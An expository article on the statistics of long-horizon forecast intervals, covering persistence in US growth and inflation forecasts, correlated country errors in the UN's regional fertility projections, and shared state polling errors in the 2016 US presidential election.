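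For US growth per head, the 90% confidence interval for d runs from −0.49 to 0.44. Doubling the horizon would cut the variance by about three quarters at the lower end, but by only 8% at the upper end. So even when a test doesn't reject d = 0, it remains unclear how wide a 50-year interval should be.

### From cosine averages to a prediction set

Müller and Watson's method starts by reducing the record to the plain average of growth and a few slow cosine-weighted averages. For T observations x_t, the weighted average number j is

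X_j = (1/T) × the sum over t of √2 × cos(πj(t − ½)/T) × x_t

The weights for X_1 fall smoothly from positive at the start of the record to negative at the end, so X_1 is positive if growth was faster in the early decades. The weights for X_2 complete one cycle, so X_2 compares the two ends of the record with the middle. Müller and Watson use twelve of these averages. In a 68-year record, the fastest-changing weights complete a cycle about every 11 years, so the averages leave out most of the effect of ordinary booms and recessions.

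The sizes of the twelve averages are the evidence about d. If d = 0, they all have about the same variance. If growth is a random walk, the standard deviation of X_j is proportional to 1/j, so X_1 is typically twelve times as large as X_12. For US growth per head, the twelve averages look much like independent draws from one distribution, but for inflation the first few are clearly larger.

Next, Müller and Watson model the joint distribution of the twelve cosine averages and the future average, measured as its difference from the past average. Each of these quantities combines many observations, so by a central limit theorem they are approximately jointly normal even if quarterly growth is not. Their variances and covariances depend only on d and a common scale, which the forecaster estimates from the cosine averages. For any value of d, the forecaster can therefore calculate the distribution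 of the future average given the cosine averages. It is a Student t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the scale from only twelve numbers.

The calculation is simplest for d = 0, where the cosine averages say nothing about whether future growth will be above or below the past average. They serve only to estimate the long-run standard deviation, which is 4.76 for quarterly growth at an annual rate. With 271 quarters of data and a horizon of 100 quarters, the 90% interval is the past average of 1.94% plus or minus

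1.78 × 4.76 × √(1/271 + 1/100) = 0.99 points

Since d is unknown, Müller and Watson then average over it. They give equal prior weight to all values from −0.4 to 1, increase the weight of values that fit the twelve averages well, and combine the resulting forecast distributions. The result is a Bayesian prediction set, which has the right coverage on average over the assumed range of d.

Averaging over d can also move the centre of the forecast. Suppose growth follows an AR(1) model and φ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. A forecast that uses the average value, 0.7, retains about 3% of today's deviation after ten years. The average of the two forecasts retains 17%, nearly all of it from the case where φ is 0.9. *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence* (Flynn, Meinert and Sastry, 2026) shows that such uncertainty necessarily makes forecasts more persistent and makes them over-react at long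 horizons. In Müller and Watson's forecasts, higher values of d give more weight to the slow growth at the end of their sample, which stretches the interval downwards.

The Bayesian set still covers too little for some values of d. When the horizon is half as long as the record, a nominal 90% set has only 81% coverage in the worst case. Even if the set is widened to work for every d between −0.4 and 1, other slow patterns can bring its coverage down to 84%. The hardest cases resemble the drifting average above, where quickly reversing noise hides a slow movement.

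Müller and Watson therefore add two parameters to describe more of these patterns. They enlarge the Bayesian set until its coverage is at least 90% for every pattern in the wider family, while keeping its average width as small as possible. The coverage guarantee holds in large samples and only for patterns in the family.

### What robustness costs in width

These are the 90% prediction sets for average US growth in GDP per head and average consumer price inflation from 2014 to 2039:

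| Assumption about persistence | Growth per head | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived correlation only (d = 0) | 0.9% to 3.0% | 1.4% to 5.7% |
| Unknown d, Bayesian set | 0.7% to 3.0% | −1.8% to 6.5% |
| Enlarged to keep 90% coverage | −0.3% to 3.0% | −2.6% to 6.8% |

Treating yearly growth as fully independent would give an interval of about 1.0% to 2.9%, almost the same as the first row. Accounting for short-lived correlation therefore makes little difference for US growth. The extra width comes from correlation that might last for decades.

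All of that extra width for growth is at the lower end. Average growth of 0.9% would raise income per head by about 25% in 25 years, while −0.3% would reduce it by about 7%. The enlarged set allows for the possibility that the slow growth before 2014 was the start of a long stagnation.

The Bayesian and enlarged sets for growth are identical at ten years, but the gap between them widens with the horizon. For the next 75 years, the Bayesian set narrows to a range of 0.9% to 2.7%, while the enlarged set widens to a range of −0.9% to 3.2%.

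A forecaster could narrow the enlarged set by using more cosine averages. With 24 instead of twelve, the 25-year set for growth runs from 0.0% to 3.0%, and with six it runs from −0.8% to 2.7%. But the additional averages describe faster movements, so the set is reliable only if the same persistence model fits both fast and slow movements. Müller and Watson chose twelve because they judged the gain in precision too small to justify this risk.

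Assuming short-lived correlation doesn't always make the interval too narrow. The Congressional Budget Office's simulations assumed such correlation (d = 0) and treated the estimated parameters as known, yet its 80% interval for growth over 75 years roughly matched Müller and Watson's Bayesian set of 1.3% to 2.5%. Ignoring parameter uncertainty made the Office's interval too narrow, but leaving out negative values of d made it too wide, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

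### Six models tested on 150 years of data

The calculations so far show what intervals should cover if a model is right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tests how intervals from six models perform on actual economic history, using 136 series of yearly data, most of them about 150 years long. The series cover ten variables, such as growth in GDP per head, inflation and interest rates, with 7 to 18 countries for each variable.

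The three simple models are independent values around a constant average, an AR(1) model, and a random walk. The other three use Müller and Watson's cosine averages, with d fixed at 0, fixed at 1, or unknown. For unknown d, Lunsford and West use the Bayesian set without the final enlargement.

They fitted each model to the first 48 years of a series, forecast its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward one year and repeated the process. They did this once with a moving 48-year window and once with all the data up to each forecast date. They chose 68% intervals because the records are too short to estimate how often outcomes fall outside a 90% or 95% interval.

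Lunsford and West divided the variables into two groups. Plausibly stationary variables, which tend to return to a stable average, include growth in GDP, productivity, population and prices. Plausibly non-stationary ones, which may wander without returning, include interest rates and the share of GDP that goes to investment. These are the median coverage rates of the 68% intervals:

| Model | Stationary, 10 years | Stationary, 25 years | Non-stationary, 10 years | Non-stationary, 25 years |
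|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 42% | 13% | 9% |
| AR(1) | 70% | 66% | 55% | 40% |
| Random walk | 95% | 98% | 70% | 72% |
| Cosine, d = 0 | 64% | 58% | 35% | 22% |
| Cosine, unknown d | 73% | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| Cosine, d = 1 | 77% | 86% | 63% | 61% |

Lunsford and West (2024) conclude that, at horizons of 10 and 25 years, the AR(1) model and the cosine model with unknown d are reasonably well calibrated for stationary variables, and the random walk is for non-stationary ones. They reach the same conclusions in the published version (2026). In the 2024 version, they found no well-calibrated model for either group at 50 years.

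Coverage rates varied widely around the medians. For the random walk on non-stationary variables at 25 years, the middle half of the rates ran from 39% to 84%. Lunsford and West still consider the random walk acceptable because, when they pooled all the series, the outcomes were spread fairly evenly across the forecast distributions.

### Whether elaborate methods are needed

At up to 25 years, these results give little reason to prefer the cosine model with unknown d to an AR(1) model. The two models' coverage is nearly the same in all four columns, and an AR(1) model is much easier to fit and explain.

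Estimates of the AR(1) coefficient φ tend to be too low in short samples, so Lunsford and West raise them. With 48 years of data and an estimate of 0.6, the correction adds about 0.06. If the corrected value reaches 1, they use a random walk instead.

Choosing the right type of model matters more than using an elaborate one. An AR(1) interval for a non-stationary variable covers only 40% of outcomes at 25 years instead of 68%. Random-walk intervals for stationary variables cover almost all outcomes, but they are typically 14 times as wide as intervals that assume independence. Müller and Watson's method was meant to spare forecasters this choice, but with unknown d it did no better than the AR(1) model on the non-stationary variables.

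Lunsford and West sorted the variables using persistence estimates from the whole test period, which a forecaster in 1919 couldn't have done. But the choice is fairly clear for most variables. For example, the median φ is 1.00 for long-term interest rates and 0.24 for GDP growth. Sorting each series individually also made no material difference to the coverage rates.

Lunsford and West's *Online-Only Appendix* (2024) shows that, when variables are forecast singly, ignoring correlation did little harm for GDP growth. The independent model's intervals had median coverage of 65% at ten years and 70% at 25, compared with 70% and 72% for the AR(1) model. For population growth, coverage was only 28% and 24% with the independent model, compared with 70% and 67% with the AR(1) model. An AR(1) model is therefore a sensible default for variables of this kind.

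The good result for GDP growth is some evidence against a large drift, because in the example with the drifting average, a naive 68% interval for the next 25 years would cover only about 53% of outcomes. But falling volatility may have hidden some drift. The standard deviation of yearly US growth per head was 7.8% from 1901 to 1946 and 2.4% from 1947 to 2014. Intervals fitted to the more volatile years were wide enough to contain a fair amount of drift in the later ones.

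### How few independent tests there are

This evidence rests on very few separate 25-year spans. For GDP growth, each country supplies 78 forecasts at that horizon, but at most four of them don't overlap. If a perfectly calibrated 68% interval were tested on four independent spans, its coverage rate would have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Half of Lunsford and West's AR(1) coverage rates for stationary variables lie between 53% and 78%, which is about as much spread as luck alone could produce.

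Adding countries provides less information than their number suggests, because they went through the same wars, depressions and booms. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, found an average correlation of 0.58 between the long-run trends in GDP per head of 113 countries. Forecast errors may be less correlated than these trends, because income levels mostly rise. If the correlation between errors were half as large, 17 countries would provide about as much information about the average error as three independent ones.

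The problem is worst for 50-year forecasts, because each country has at most two 50-year spans that don't overlap. For the stationary variables, 53% of outcomes fell in the top fifth of the independent model's forecast distribution, where only 20% should have. Many of these high outcomes probably reflect the same period of high growth and inflation after the Second World War, so they are weak evidence about how the models would perform in another half-century.

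Müller and Watson partly avoid this shortage by using daily financial data. In their method, a forecast is long-range if its horizon is long relative to the record, so they forecast the average of the next 130 days from the previous 260. This gave 178 separate test periods for US share prices and 115 for the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills.

For share returns, which have little persistence, nominal 90% intervals covered 88% of outcomes with d = 0 and 93% with the enlarged sets. For the interest rate, they covered 24% with d = 0 and 85% with the enlarged sets. These results are much stronger evidence that the method can handle persistence, but they come from markets over months. Over decades, an economy can also change in ways that interest rates do not within a year.

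### Correct intervals that are too wide to use

An official planning a pension system may find a range from −0.3% to 3.0% of little use. The enlarged set is also wider than necessary if growth has no slow component. In Müller and Watson's simulations with independent growth, the nominal 90% sets covered 95% of outcomes.

But much of the extra width covers unlikely outcomes. The 67% sets for the same 25 years of US growth are 1.4% to 2.5% with d = 0, 1.3% to 2.6% with unknown d, and 1.2% to 2.6% after enlargement. An official who needs only a likely range can use any of them. The choice matters more for someone who must prepare for a bad outcome, such as 25 years of almost no growth.

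Lunsford and West use the Winkler score, which penalizes intervals both for being wide and for missing the outcome, so lower is better. For a 68% interval, the score is the width plus 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. An interval from 1% to 3% scores 2 if it contains the outcome, and 3.25 if the outcome is 3.2%.

For stationary variables at 25 years, the AR(1) intervals were typically about 50% wider than the independent model's. This improved coverage but left the median score almost the same (0.99 times as high). For non-stationary variables, the AR(1) and random-walk scores were about 20% lower than the independent model's. Lower scores are better, so the wider intervals were clearly an improvement for these variables.

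*Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) studies a different problem, intervals for inflation figures that statisticians later revise, and also finds that robust intervals gain coverage mainly by being wider. In the development data, nominal 90% intervals that assumed independence had median worst-case coverage that was 25 to 29 percentage points too low. Widening them to match the robust intervals, without moving their centres, cut the shortfall to less than half a percentage point. In most of the later comparisons, however, the narrower intervals that assumed independence scored better.

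Unrepresentative past data can also produce a wide interval. Müller and Watson imagine a forecaster in 1946 who uses growth since 1901 and assumes d = 0. The 67% interval for average growth over the next 46 years would have been 0.1% to 3.7%. Calculated with the lower volatility that followed, it would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Actual growth averaged 2.1%. The first interval looks too wide now, but in 1946 many forecasters expected growth to return to its 1930s pattern.

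More data can narrow the intervals somewhat. Müller, Stock and Watson combined records from 113 countries, some going back to 1900, and got tighter intervals than each country's own record would give. Their forecasts of income a century ahead were still very uncertain. They estimate that a typical gap between a country's income and the global trend takes between 78 and 502 years to halve, so even a 118-year record may cover only a fraction of that time.

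## Regional fertility forecasts and correlation between countries

The United Nations' fertility model gave intervals for single countries that contained the outcome about as often as they should, but regional intervals built from the same forecasts were too narrow. This was because the model left out within-period correlation, here the correlation between different countries' errors in the same years.

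### The total fertility rate and the UN's model

The total fertility rate for a given period is the average number of children women would have if they lived through all their childbearing years and had children at that period's rate for each age. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable in the long run.

The UN's model describes how the total fertility rate changes, originally in five-year steps. While fertility is falling from a high level, the model subtracts an expected decline, which depends on the current level, and adds a random error. Once the decline is over, fertility follows an AR(1) model around a long-run level. A country at the start of its decline has little data of its own, so the model also draws on the pace of decline in other countries, as Alkema, Gerland and colleagues explain in *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections*. This sharing makes it a Bayesian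 hierarchical model.

The model therefore allows for correlation over time, but its original version treated the random errors of different countries as independent. If a recession leads couples in several neighbouring countries to postpone having children, the forecasts for all of those countries will be too high at the same time.

### The average of equally correlated errors

Suppose a region has n countries of equal size, each forecast error has variance σ², and the errors of any two countries have correlation ρ. Each pair then has a covariance of ρσ², and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. By the identity for the variance of a sum, the n errors together have a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

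σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If forecast errors in n countries each have variance σ² and are independent, the error of the regional average has variance σ²/n. A correlation of ρ between each pair of countries multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With ten countries and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large. A 95% interval that assumes independence is then too narrow by a factor of √2.8, or 1.67, and contains the regional average only about 76% of the time.

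A correlation of 0.2 is weak, since knowing one country's error would explain only 4% of the variance of another's. It matters because averaging removes most of the country-specific error but none of the shared error. The naive interval therefore gets worse as the number of countries grows, covering 93% of outcomes with two countries but only 45% with fifty. Even with thousands of countries, the variance of the average would not fall below ρσ², which here equals the variance of an average over five independent countries. The formula also applies to polling errors that several states share in one election, or to errors at different hours of the same day.

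### Right for countries, too narrow for regions

In *Regional probabilistic fertility forecasting by modeling between-country correlations*, Fosdick and Raftery (2014) tested the UN's model on 22 regions. They fitted it to data from 1950 to 1990 and forecast four five-year periods, from 1990–1995 to 2005–2010. For each region, they averaged the countries' fertility rates, giving more weight to countries with more women.

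When Fosdick and Raftery assumed independent errors, their 80% intervals for regional fertility contained 68% of the outcomes, the 90% intervals 78% and the 95% intervals 89%. If the errors were normally distributed, this coverage means that regional errors were typically about 1.3 times as large as the intervals implied. An earlier test, which they cite, had found that coverage for single countries was approximately correct.

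Only the intervals for the regional aggregates were too narrow, so the missing covariances between countries are the likely cause. If the country intervals had also been too narrow, the cause might have been underestimated error variances. A forecaster who checked only the country intervals would not have found the problem.

When both countries in a pair had fewer than three children per woman, the estimated correlation between their errors averaged 0.37 for pairs in the same region and 0.09 for pairs in different regions. Fosdick and Raftery also tested each pair's correlation at the 5% level. About 17% of the low-fertility pairs had a significant correlation, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Among pairs with more than three children per woman, only 3% did.

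### Too few periods to estimate each pair

The simplest correction would be to estimate the correlation for each pair of countries and use it in the forecast, but there is little data for each pair. The data cover at most 11 five-year periods, and a period is usable only if both countries had already begun their fertility decline. Of the 19,110 pairs, 2,775 had 11 usable periods and about a quarter had five or fewer.

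With 11 periods, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, which is too large to distinguish a true correlation of 0.2 from zero. With five periods, the standard error is about 0.45. Eleven periods are also far too few to estimate the correlations among 196 countries jointly, because an ordinary estimate would imply that some combinations of countries have no forecast error.

Pooling solves much of this problem. A single pair of countries provides almost no information about correlation, but hundreds of pairs of neighbours provide a fair amount about how correlated neighbours usually are.

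### Correlation from borders, colonizers and regions

Fosdick and Raftery therefore calculate each pair's correlation from three yes-or-no questions. They start from a base value and add a fixed amount for each yes. The amounts are larger if both countries have fewer than five children per woman:

| | Both countries below five children | At least one at five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.11 | 0.05 |
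| Shared border | +0.26 | +0.06 |
| Common colonizer after 1945 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Same UN region | +0.09 | +0.02 |

France and Germany share a border and belong to the same UN region, so their correlation is 0.11 + 0.26 + 0.09 = 0.46. France and Spain share a border but are in different UN regions, so their correlation is 0.37. France and Austria are in the same region but don't share a border, so theirs is 0.20. France and Japan share neither a border nor a region, so theirs is 0.11.

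The questions about borders and colonizers come from a database on pairs of countries that also included shared languages and the distance between capitals. Fosdick and Raftery added the question about UN regions. They wanted characteristics that rarely change, because using the ratio of two countries' incomes in a forecast to 2100, for example, would require forecasting those incomes first. The threshold of five children is the value that fitted the errors best.

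The coefficients are less certain than they appear in the table. In a preliminary analysis of pairs with fewer than three children per woman, a common colonizer added 0.27 to the correlation, more than a shared border did, but in the final model it adds only 0.05. The two analyses used different pairs and different methods, but such a large change suggests that the colonial effect is poorly determined.

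The overall size of the correlations has better support. Fosdick and Raftery compare them with estimates from places with long, reliable records. Keilman and Pham found an average correlation of 0.33 among 18 European countries, and Wilson and Bell found 0.40 between Queensland and the rest of Australia. With a correlation of 0.33, the average of 18 equally large countries is about as uncertain as the average of three independent countries.

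Adding up fixed amounts can produce a set of correlations that no real errors could have. For example, if A's errors closely follow B's and B's closely follow C's, then A's and C's cannot be unrelated. Fosdick and Raftery correct this by splitting the table of correlations into independent components, setting any negative variances to zero, and rescaling the result. When all countries have completed their fertility decline, only two of the variances are negative, both slightly, so the correction barely changes the correlations.

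### Why the country intervals stay the same

The correction changes only the correlation between countries' forecast errors. Each country's own error keeps the same variance, so its forecast interval stays the same.

A simulation draws errors for all countries at once, calculates each country's fertility, and repeats this many times. Correlation between the errors doesn't change the average or spread of France's draws. But it means that high draws for France come more often with high draws for Germany and Belgium, so the regional average varies more.

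For the same reason, testing forecasts for single countries cannot show whether the correlations are right. The correlations affect only the forecast intervals for sums, averages and differences across countries.

### Coverage after the repair

With the correlations included, coverage improved at all three levels. There were 88 regional outcomes in total, so the misses can also be counted:

| Interval | Coverage, independent errors | Coverage, correlated errors | Misses, independent | Misses, correlated | Misses expected |
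|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 75% | 28 | 22 | 17.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 84% | 19 | 14 | 8.8 |
| 95% | 89% | 94% | 10 | 5 | 4.4 |

The 95% intervals had almost exactly the right coverage, but the 80% and 90% intervals were still somewhat too narrow. Coverage was worst in 2000–2005, when the 80% intervals covered 64% of outcomes. The 90% intervals covered 73% in that period, the same as without the correction.

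Chance could explain the remaining shortfall. If the 88 tests were independent, the coverage rate of a perfect 80% interval would have a standard deviation of about four percentage points. The actual standard deviation would be larger, because all the forecasts start from 1990 and an error in the first period carries over into the next three.

The test also makes the correction for correlation look a little better than it should. Fosdick and Raftery fitted the rest of the model to data up to 1990, but estimated the correlations from data up to 2010 because the data covered so few periods. The estimated correlations therefore depend partly on the same errors used to test them.

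The better coverage also does not prove that ignoring correlation had made the intervals too narrow, because widening them for any reason would have captured more outcomes. The stronger evidence is that the intervals for individual countries were sound and that the errors themselves were correlated.

### Regions with one dominant country

Real regions have countries of very different sizes. If country i has a share p_i of the region's women and all countries have the same error variance σ², the variance of the regional average is

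σ² × (the sum of all p_i² + 2 × the sum over pairs of p_i × p_j × ρ_ij)

Northern America, here the United States and Canada, is the simplest case. The United States has 90% of the women, so the squared shares add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The correlation between the two countries' errors is 0.46, so the correlation term adds 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.46 = 0.083. This raises the variance by only 10%, because the regional forecast is mostly a forecast for the United States, and averaging would cancel little of the error even if the two countries' errors were independent.

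Fosdick and Raftery calculate the effect for every region, looking one five-year period ahead at a time when all countries have completed their fertility decline. If their correlations are right, the naive 95% intervals would have the coverage in the last column:

| Region | Countries | Share of largest country | Variance relative to independence | Coverage of naive 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
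| Eastern Africa | 18 | 26% | 3.02 | 74% |
| Western Asia | 18 | 33% | 2.57 | 78% |
| Western Europe | 7 | 43% | 1.91 | 84% |
| Southern Asia | 9 | 71% | 1.36 | 91% |
| Eastern Asia | 8 | 85% | 1.09 | 94% |

Eastern Africa has the largest effect in this table, but its intervals for 1990–2010 hardly changed, because fertility had fallen below five children per woman in few of its countries. Regions like this are one reason overall coverage in the test was 89% rather than closer to 76%. As African fertility falls, ignoring the correlation will make the intervals there too narrow by a larger margin.

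The naive intervals are also narrowest where the effect is largest. For Eastern Africa, the naive 95% interval is 0.14 children wide and the repaired one 0.25. For Northern America, the widths are 0.36 and 0.38. (The paper's text says that an even spread of population makes the regional forecast more variable, but its own formula and figures show the opposite when errors are independent.)

### Earlier assumptions of 0, 0.7 and 1

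Before this work, demographers often assumed a correlation instead of estimating one. Fosdick and Raftery report that Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov combined simulations in 1997 in which the correlation between countries was either zero or one. In 2001 the same team assumed a correlation of 0.7 between regions, without giving empirical support for it. *Regional Probabilistic Fertility Forecasting by Modeling Between-Country Correlations* (Fosdick and Raftery, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, describes these projections as mixtures of the two extremes that gave overall correlations of 0.5 and 0.7.

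Mixing can give the right variance but the wrong intervals. For the ten equal countries with a true correlation of 0.2, a forecaster might run 80% of the simulations with independent errors and 20% with identical ones. The variance of the average is then (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1)σ² = 0.28σ², which is correct. But most of the simulated averages lie too close to the centre and a few lie too far out, so the 80% interval covers only about two-thirds of outcomes, while the 95% interval covers 97%.

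The assumed correlation of 0.7 between regions is probably too high for errors over five years. Errors in regional averages are more closely correlated than errors for single countries, because averaging removes some country-specific error. But if each region has ten equal countries, correlations of 0.37 within regions and 0.09 between them imply a correlation of only about 0.21 between regional averages. If ten such regions made up the world, assuming 0.7 would make the world interval about 1.6 times as wide as necessary.

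Someone who averages the published upper limits of ten countries' forecast intervals to get an upper limit for the region is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the countries' errors are perfectly correlated. If the true correlation is 0.2, the resulting interval is almost twice as wide as it should be.

### The UN's projections since 2014

The UN issued its first official probabilistic population projections in July 2014, and Alkema and colleagues report that the UN was already using Fosdick and Raftery's correlations for groups of countries. According to Alexander and Raftery, in *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections*, the regular *World Population Prospects* first included probabilistic projections in 2015.

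The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the flagship report on its website in September 2026, still uses the method, with the same three questions about each pair of countries. The UN computes 2,000 possible futures for each country, adds up the countries within each future, and takes the regional interval from the 2,000 totals. The model now works in single years, but Fosdick and Raftery estimated their correlations from five-year periods. Yearly errors may be less correlated if a change in behaviour takes several years to spread from one country to the next.

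The UN adjusts each simulated future so that net migration adds up to zero worldwide. This creates some negative correlation between countries' migration forecasts, since one country's unexpected immigrants must have left another.

The UN adds no correlation between countries to its life expectancy forecasts, and Fosdick and Raftery cite a study that found no evidence of any. They point out that the correlation left between countries' errors depends on how much the model already explains. But the Covid-19 pandemic lowered life expectancy across much of the world in 2020 and 2021, the kind of shared error that an assumption of independence leaves out. The UN excluded the estimates for 2020 to 2023 when it fitted the model, so its intervals make little allowance for another such shock.

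Forecasts to 2100 also depend on the level at which fertility is assumed to settle eventually, and short-term errors are little help in judging that assumption. In the version of the model that Fosdick and Raftery tested, fertility in every country eventually fluctuated around 2.1 children per woman, so an error in that number would affect the forecasts for all countries at once.

Suppose the true level is 1.9. Far in the future, the model's 95% interval for a single country would still cover about 85% of outcomes. For a region of ten equal countries, even an interval that correctly assumed a correlation of 0.2 would cover only about 59%, because it is narrower but its centre is off by the same amount.

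The UN has since relaxed this assumption. The model now estimates a separate long-run level for each country from that country's record and those of other low-fertility countries. Based on the 39 countries that had reached this phase by 2023, the average for 2100 is 1.62 children per woman, with a 95% interval of 1.33 to 1.85, well below the old value of 2.1.

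## State polls in the 2016 US presidential election

In the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at between 71% and more than 99%. They used largely the same polls and expected her to win the same states. They disagreed mostly because they made different assumptions about how large an error the polls in all the states might share. Such a shared error is another example of within-period correlation, here between states rather than countries.

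A US presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. Clinton won the national vote by 2.1 percentage points, but Donald Trump won the presidency with 306 electoral votes.

### From state polls to a national probability

A forecaster begins by averaging the polls in each state. In a poll of 800 people in a close race, random sampling alone gives a candidate's lead a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Sampling errors are independent between polls, so the average of 20 such polls has a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

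But if all the polls also share an error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average of 20 polls has a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Even 2,000 polls would only bring it down to 3.0.

Polls share errors because pollsters use similar methods and have trouble reaching the same people. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues found in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* that many state polls in 2016 included too many college graduates, who leaned towards Clinton, and that the pollsters did not correct for this. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week, and they strongly favoured Trump. Both problems affected many states at once.

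On the morning of the election, according to Chance's *Epic Fail?*, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 21.1% chance of winning Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin. He won all three. If the errors in the three states were independent, his chance of winning all three would be the product of these probabilities, or 0.8%. If the errors were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8 between each pair, it would be about 10%.

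Forecasters can include this correlation in simulations of the election. FiveThirtyEight drew a national polling error and errors for particular regions and demographic groups, so in some simulations Clinton did worse than expected across the whole Midwest. Her forecast probability of winning was the share of simulations in which she reached 270 electoral votes.

### Five forecasts from similar polls

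The Independent reported that FiveThirtyEight's final forecast gave Clinton a 71.4% chance of winning, compared with 85% from the New York Times and 98% from HuffPost. In Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* (2016), Drew Linzer describes his own forecast, which put her chance at 88%.

The fifth forecaster, the neuroscientist Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium, published more than one figure. His method first calculated the probability of every possible electoral-vote total, treating the states' errors as independent. It then calculated how far all the state polls would have to shift together to produce a tie. Wang called this distance, which works like a lead in percentage points, the Meta-Margin.

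Wang accounted for correlation only in the last step, which turned this lead into a probability. He assumed that the shared error followed a wide-tailed Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, so he had only the error's typical size left to choose.

Two days before the election, in *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (2016), Wang explained that the site's long-standing figure of 98% to 99% came from a typical error of 0.5 points. He added that 1.1 points was more reasonable and would give 95%. By Election Day the lead had fallen from 2.6 to 2.2 points, and Wang (2016), in *Final Projections 2016*, gave Clinton a 93% chance using the 1.1-point error. The same formula shows how much depends on this number:

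| Lead | Typical shared error | Clinton's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 points | 0.5 points | 99.3% |
| 2.6 points | 1.1 points | 95% |
| 2.2 points | 1.1 points | 93% |
| 2.2 points | 2 points | 82% |
| 2.2 points | 4 points | 69% |

The following month, Wang wrote in a post for the Princeton Election Consortium that he had set the shared error below one point, while FiveThirtyEight's uncertainty corresponded to about four. With a normal distribution, a 2.2-point lead and a four-point standard deviation give a 71% chance of winning, the same as FiveThirtyEight's figure. The four points are Wang's own summary of a much more complicated model, so the match is less impressive than it looks, but it does show that a different shared error is enough to explain the gap between the two forecasts.

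In a later account, written with the 2020 election in mind, Wang told readers of the Princeton Election Consortium that the 93% came from a lead of 1.1 points. Under a normal distribution, that lead would give 93% with a standard deviation of 0.75 and 61% with a standard deviation of 4. The Election Day post is probably the better record, since its lead of 2.2 and error of 1.1 reproduce the 93% exactly. With either lead, a larger shared error makes the forecast much less certain.

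### What a single shared error leaves out

This calculation moves every state by the same amount, but the polling errors in 2016 differed widely between states. Kennedy and colleagues found that the polls overestimated Clinton's margin by an average of 6.5 points in Wisconsin and 5.2 in Ohio. The polls were nearly right in Virginia and overestimated Trump in Colorado and Nevada. National polls had Clinton ahead by about 3 points, about one point more than her actual lead.

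Wang argued that regional detail helps with forecasts for individual states but adds little to the national probability. This is reasonable if the forecaster chooses a shared error large enough for the states likely to decide the election. A forecaster who based the shared error on national polls would have greatly underestimated the polling miss in the Midwest in 2016.

The calculation also ignores undecided voters. Late in the 2016 campaign, as many as 12% of voters were undecided or supported a third-party candidate, and Linzer wrote afterwards that this should have made most forecasts, including his own, less certain.

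Allowing for a larger shared error moves the leader's chance of winning towards 50% but never below it. Linzer says FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance because it trusted the polls less, not because it read them as more favourable to him. To make Trump the favourite, a forecaster would have had to know the direction of the error. Quanta Magazine's *The Devil in the Polling Data* gives the example of a hypothetical state with polls like Michigan's, where knowing that the polls were four points too favourable to Clinton would reduce her chance of winning from 99% to 37%.

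### How large shared errors have been

The forecasters who chose a small shared error had evidence from past elections. Before the vote, Linzer wrote that polling errors were less correlated across states than people might expect. In 2012 the polls had underestimated Barack Obama slightly on average but overestimated him in 22 states. Wang put the typical shared error over the previous six presidential elections at 0.6 points, and found no precedent for a five-point error against the leader in all the states.

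The trouble is that each election supplies only one shared error, however many polls there are. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*, give these errors for polls from the last two weeks of each campaign. A positive number means that the polls overestimated the Democrat's margin:

| Election | State polls, average error | State polls, average size of error | National polls, average error |
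|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −1.7 | 4.7 | −3.3 |
| 2004 | +1.1 | 3.3 | +1.4 |
| 2008 | +0.2 | 3.5 | −0.1 |
| 2012 | −1.9 | 3.2 | −3.0 |
| 2016 | +3.3 | 5.7 | +1.0 |
| 2020 | +4.0 | 4.8 | +3.7 |
| 2024 | +2.6 | 3.0 | +2.5 |

The first column roughly measures the shared error, because errors in opposite directions cancel in it. If shared errors are normally distributed around zero and independent from one election to the next, the four elections before 2016 imply a standard deviation of 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 4.0. Four elections were too few to rule out either Wang's 1.1 points or FiveThirtyEight's four, though 0.5 looks too low.

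Older elections would have suggested a larger error. Kennedy and colleagues report that national polls missed by an average of 2.0 points in either direction since 1992, but by 3.8 points since 1936. A forecaster had to decide whether polls from the 1940s were still relevant.

The estimated standard deviation across all seven elections is 2.4 points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to about 5. A lead of 2.2 points would then give about an 82% chance of winning. Wang planned to use two points as the minimum for 2020.

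State polls in 2024 had an average absolute error of 3.0 points, the smallest since 1944, but they shared nearly all of that error. The average signed error was 2.6 points in the Democrats' favour, so averaging more polls would have removed very little of it. In 2008 the average absolute error was slightly larger, at 3.5 points, but the errors almost completely cancelled when the polls were averaged.

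Polls in the swing states also agreed closely with one another in 2024. Pasek and colleagues tested whether pollsters had adjusted their results to match their competitors' and found no evidence of it. They think the polls probably agreed because more pollsters now adjust their samples by party or past vote. This reduces the differences between polls, but they can still all be wrong by the same amount. A forecaster therefore can't judge the shared error from how closely the polls agree.

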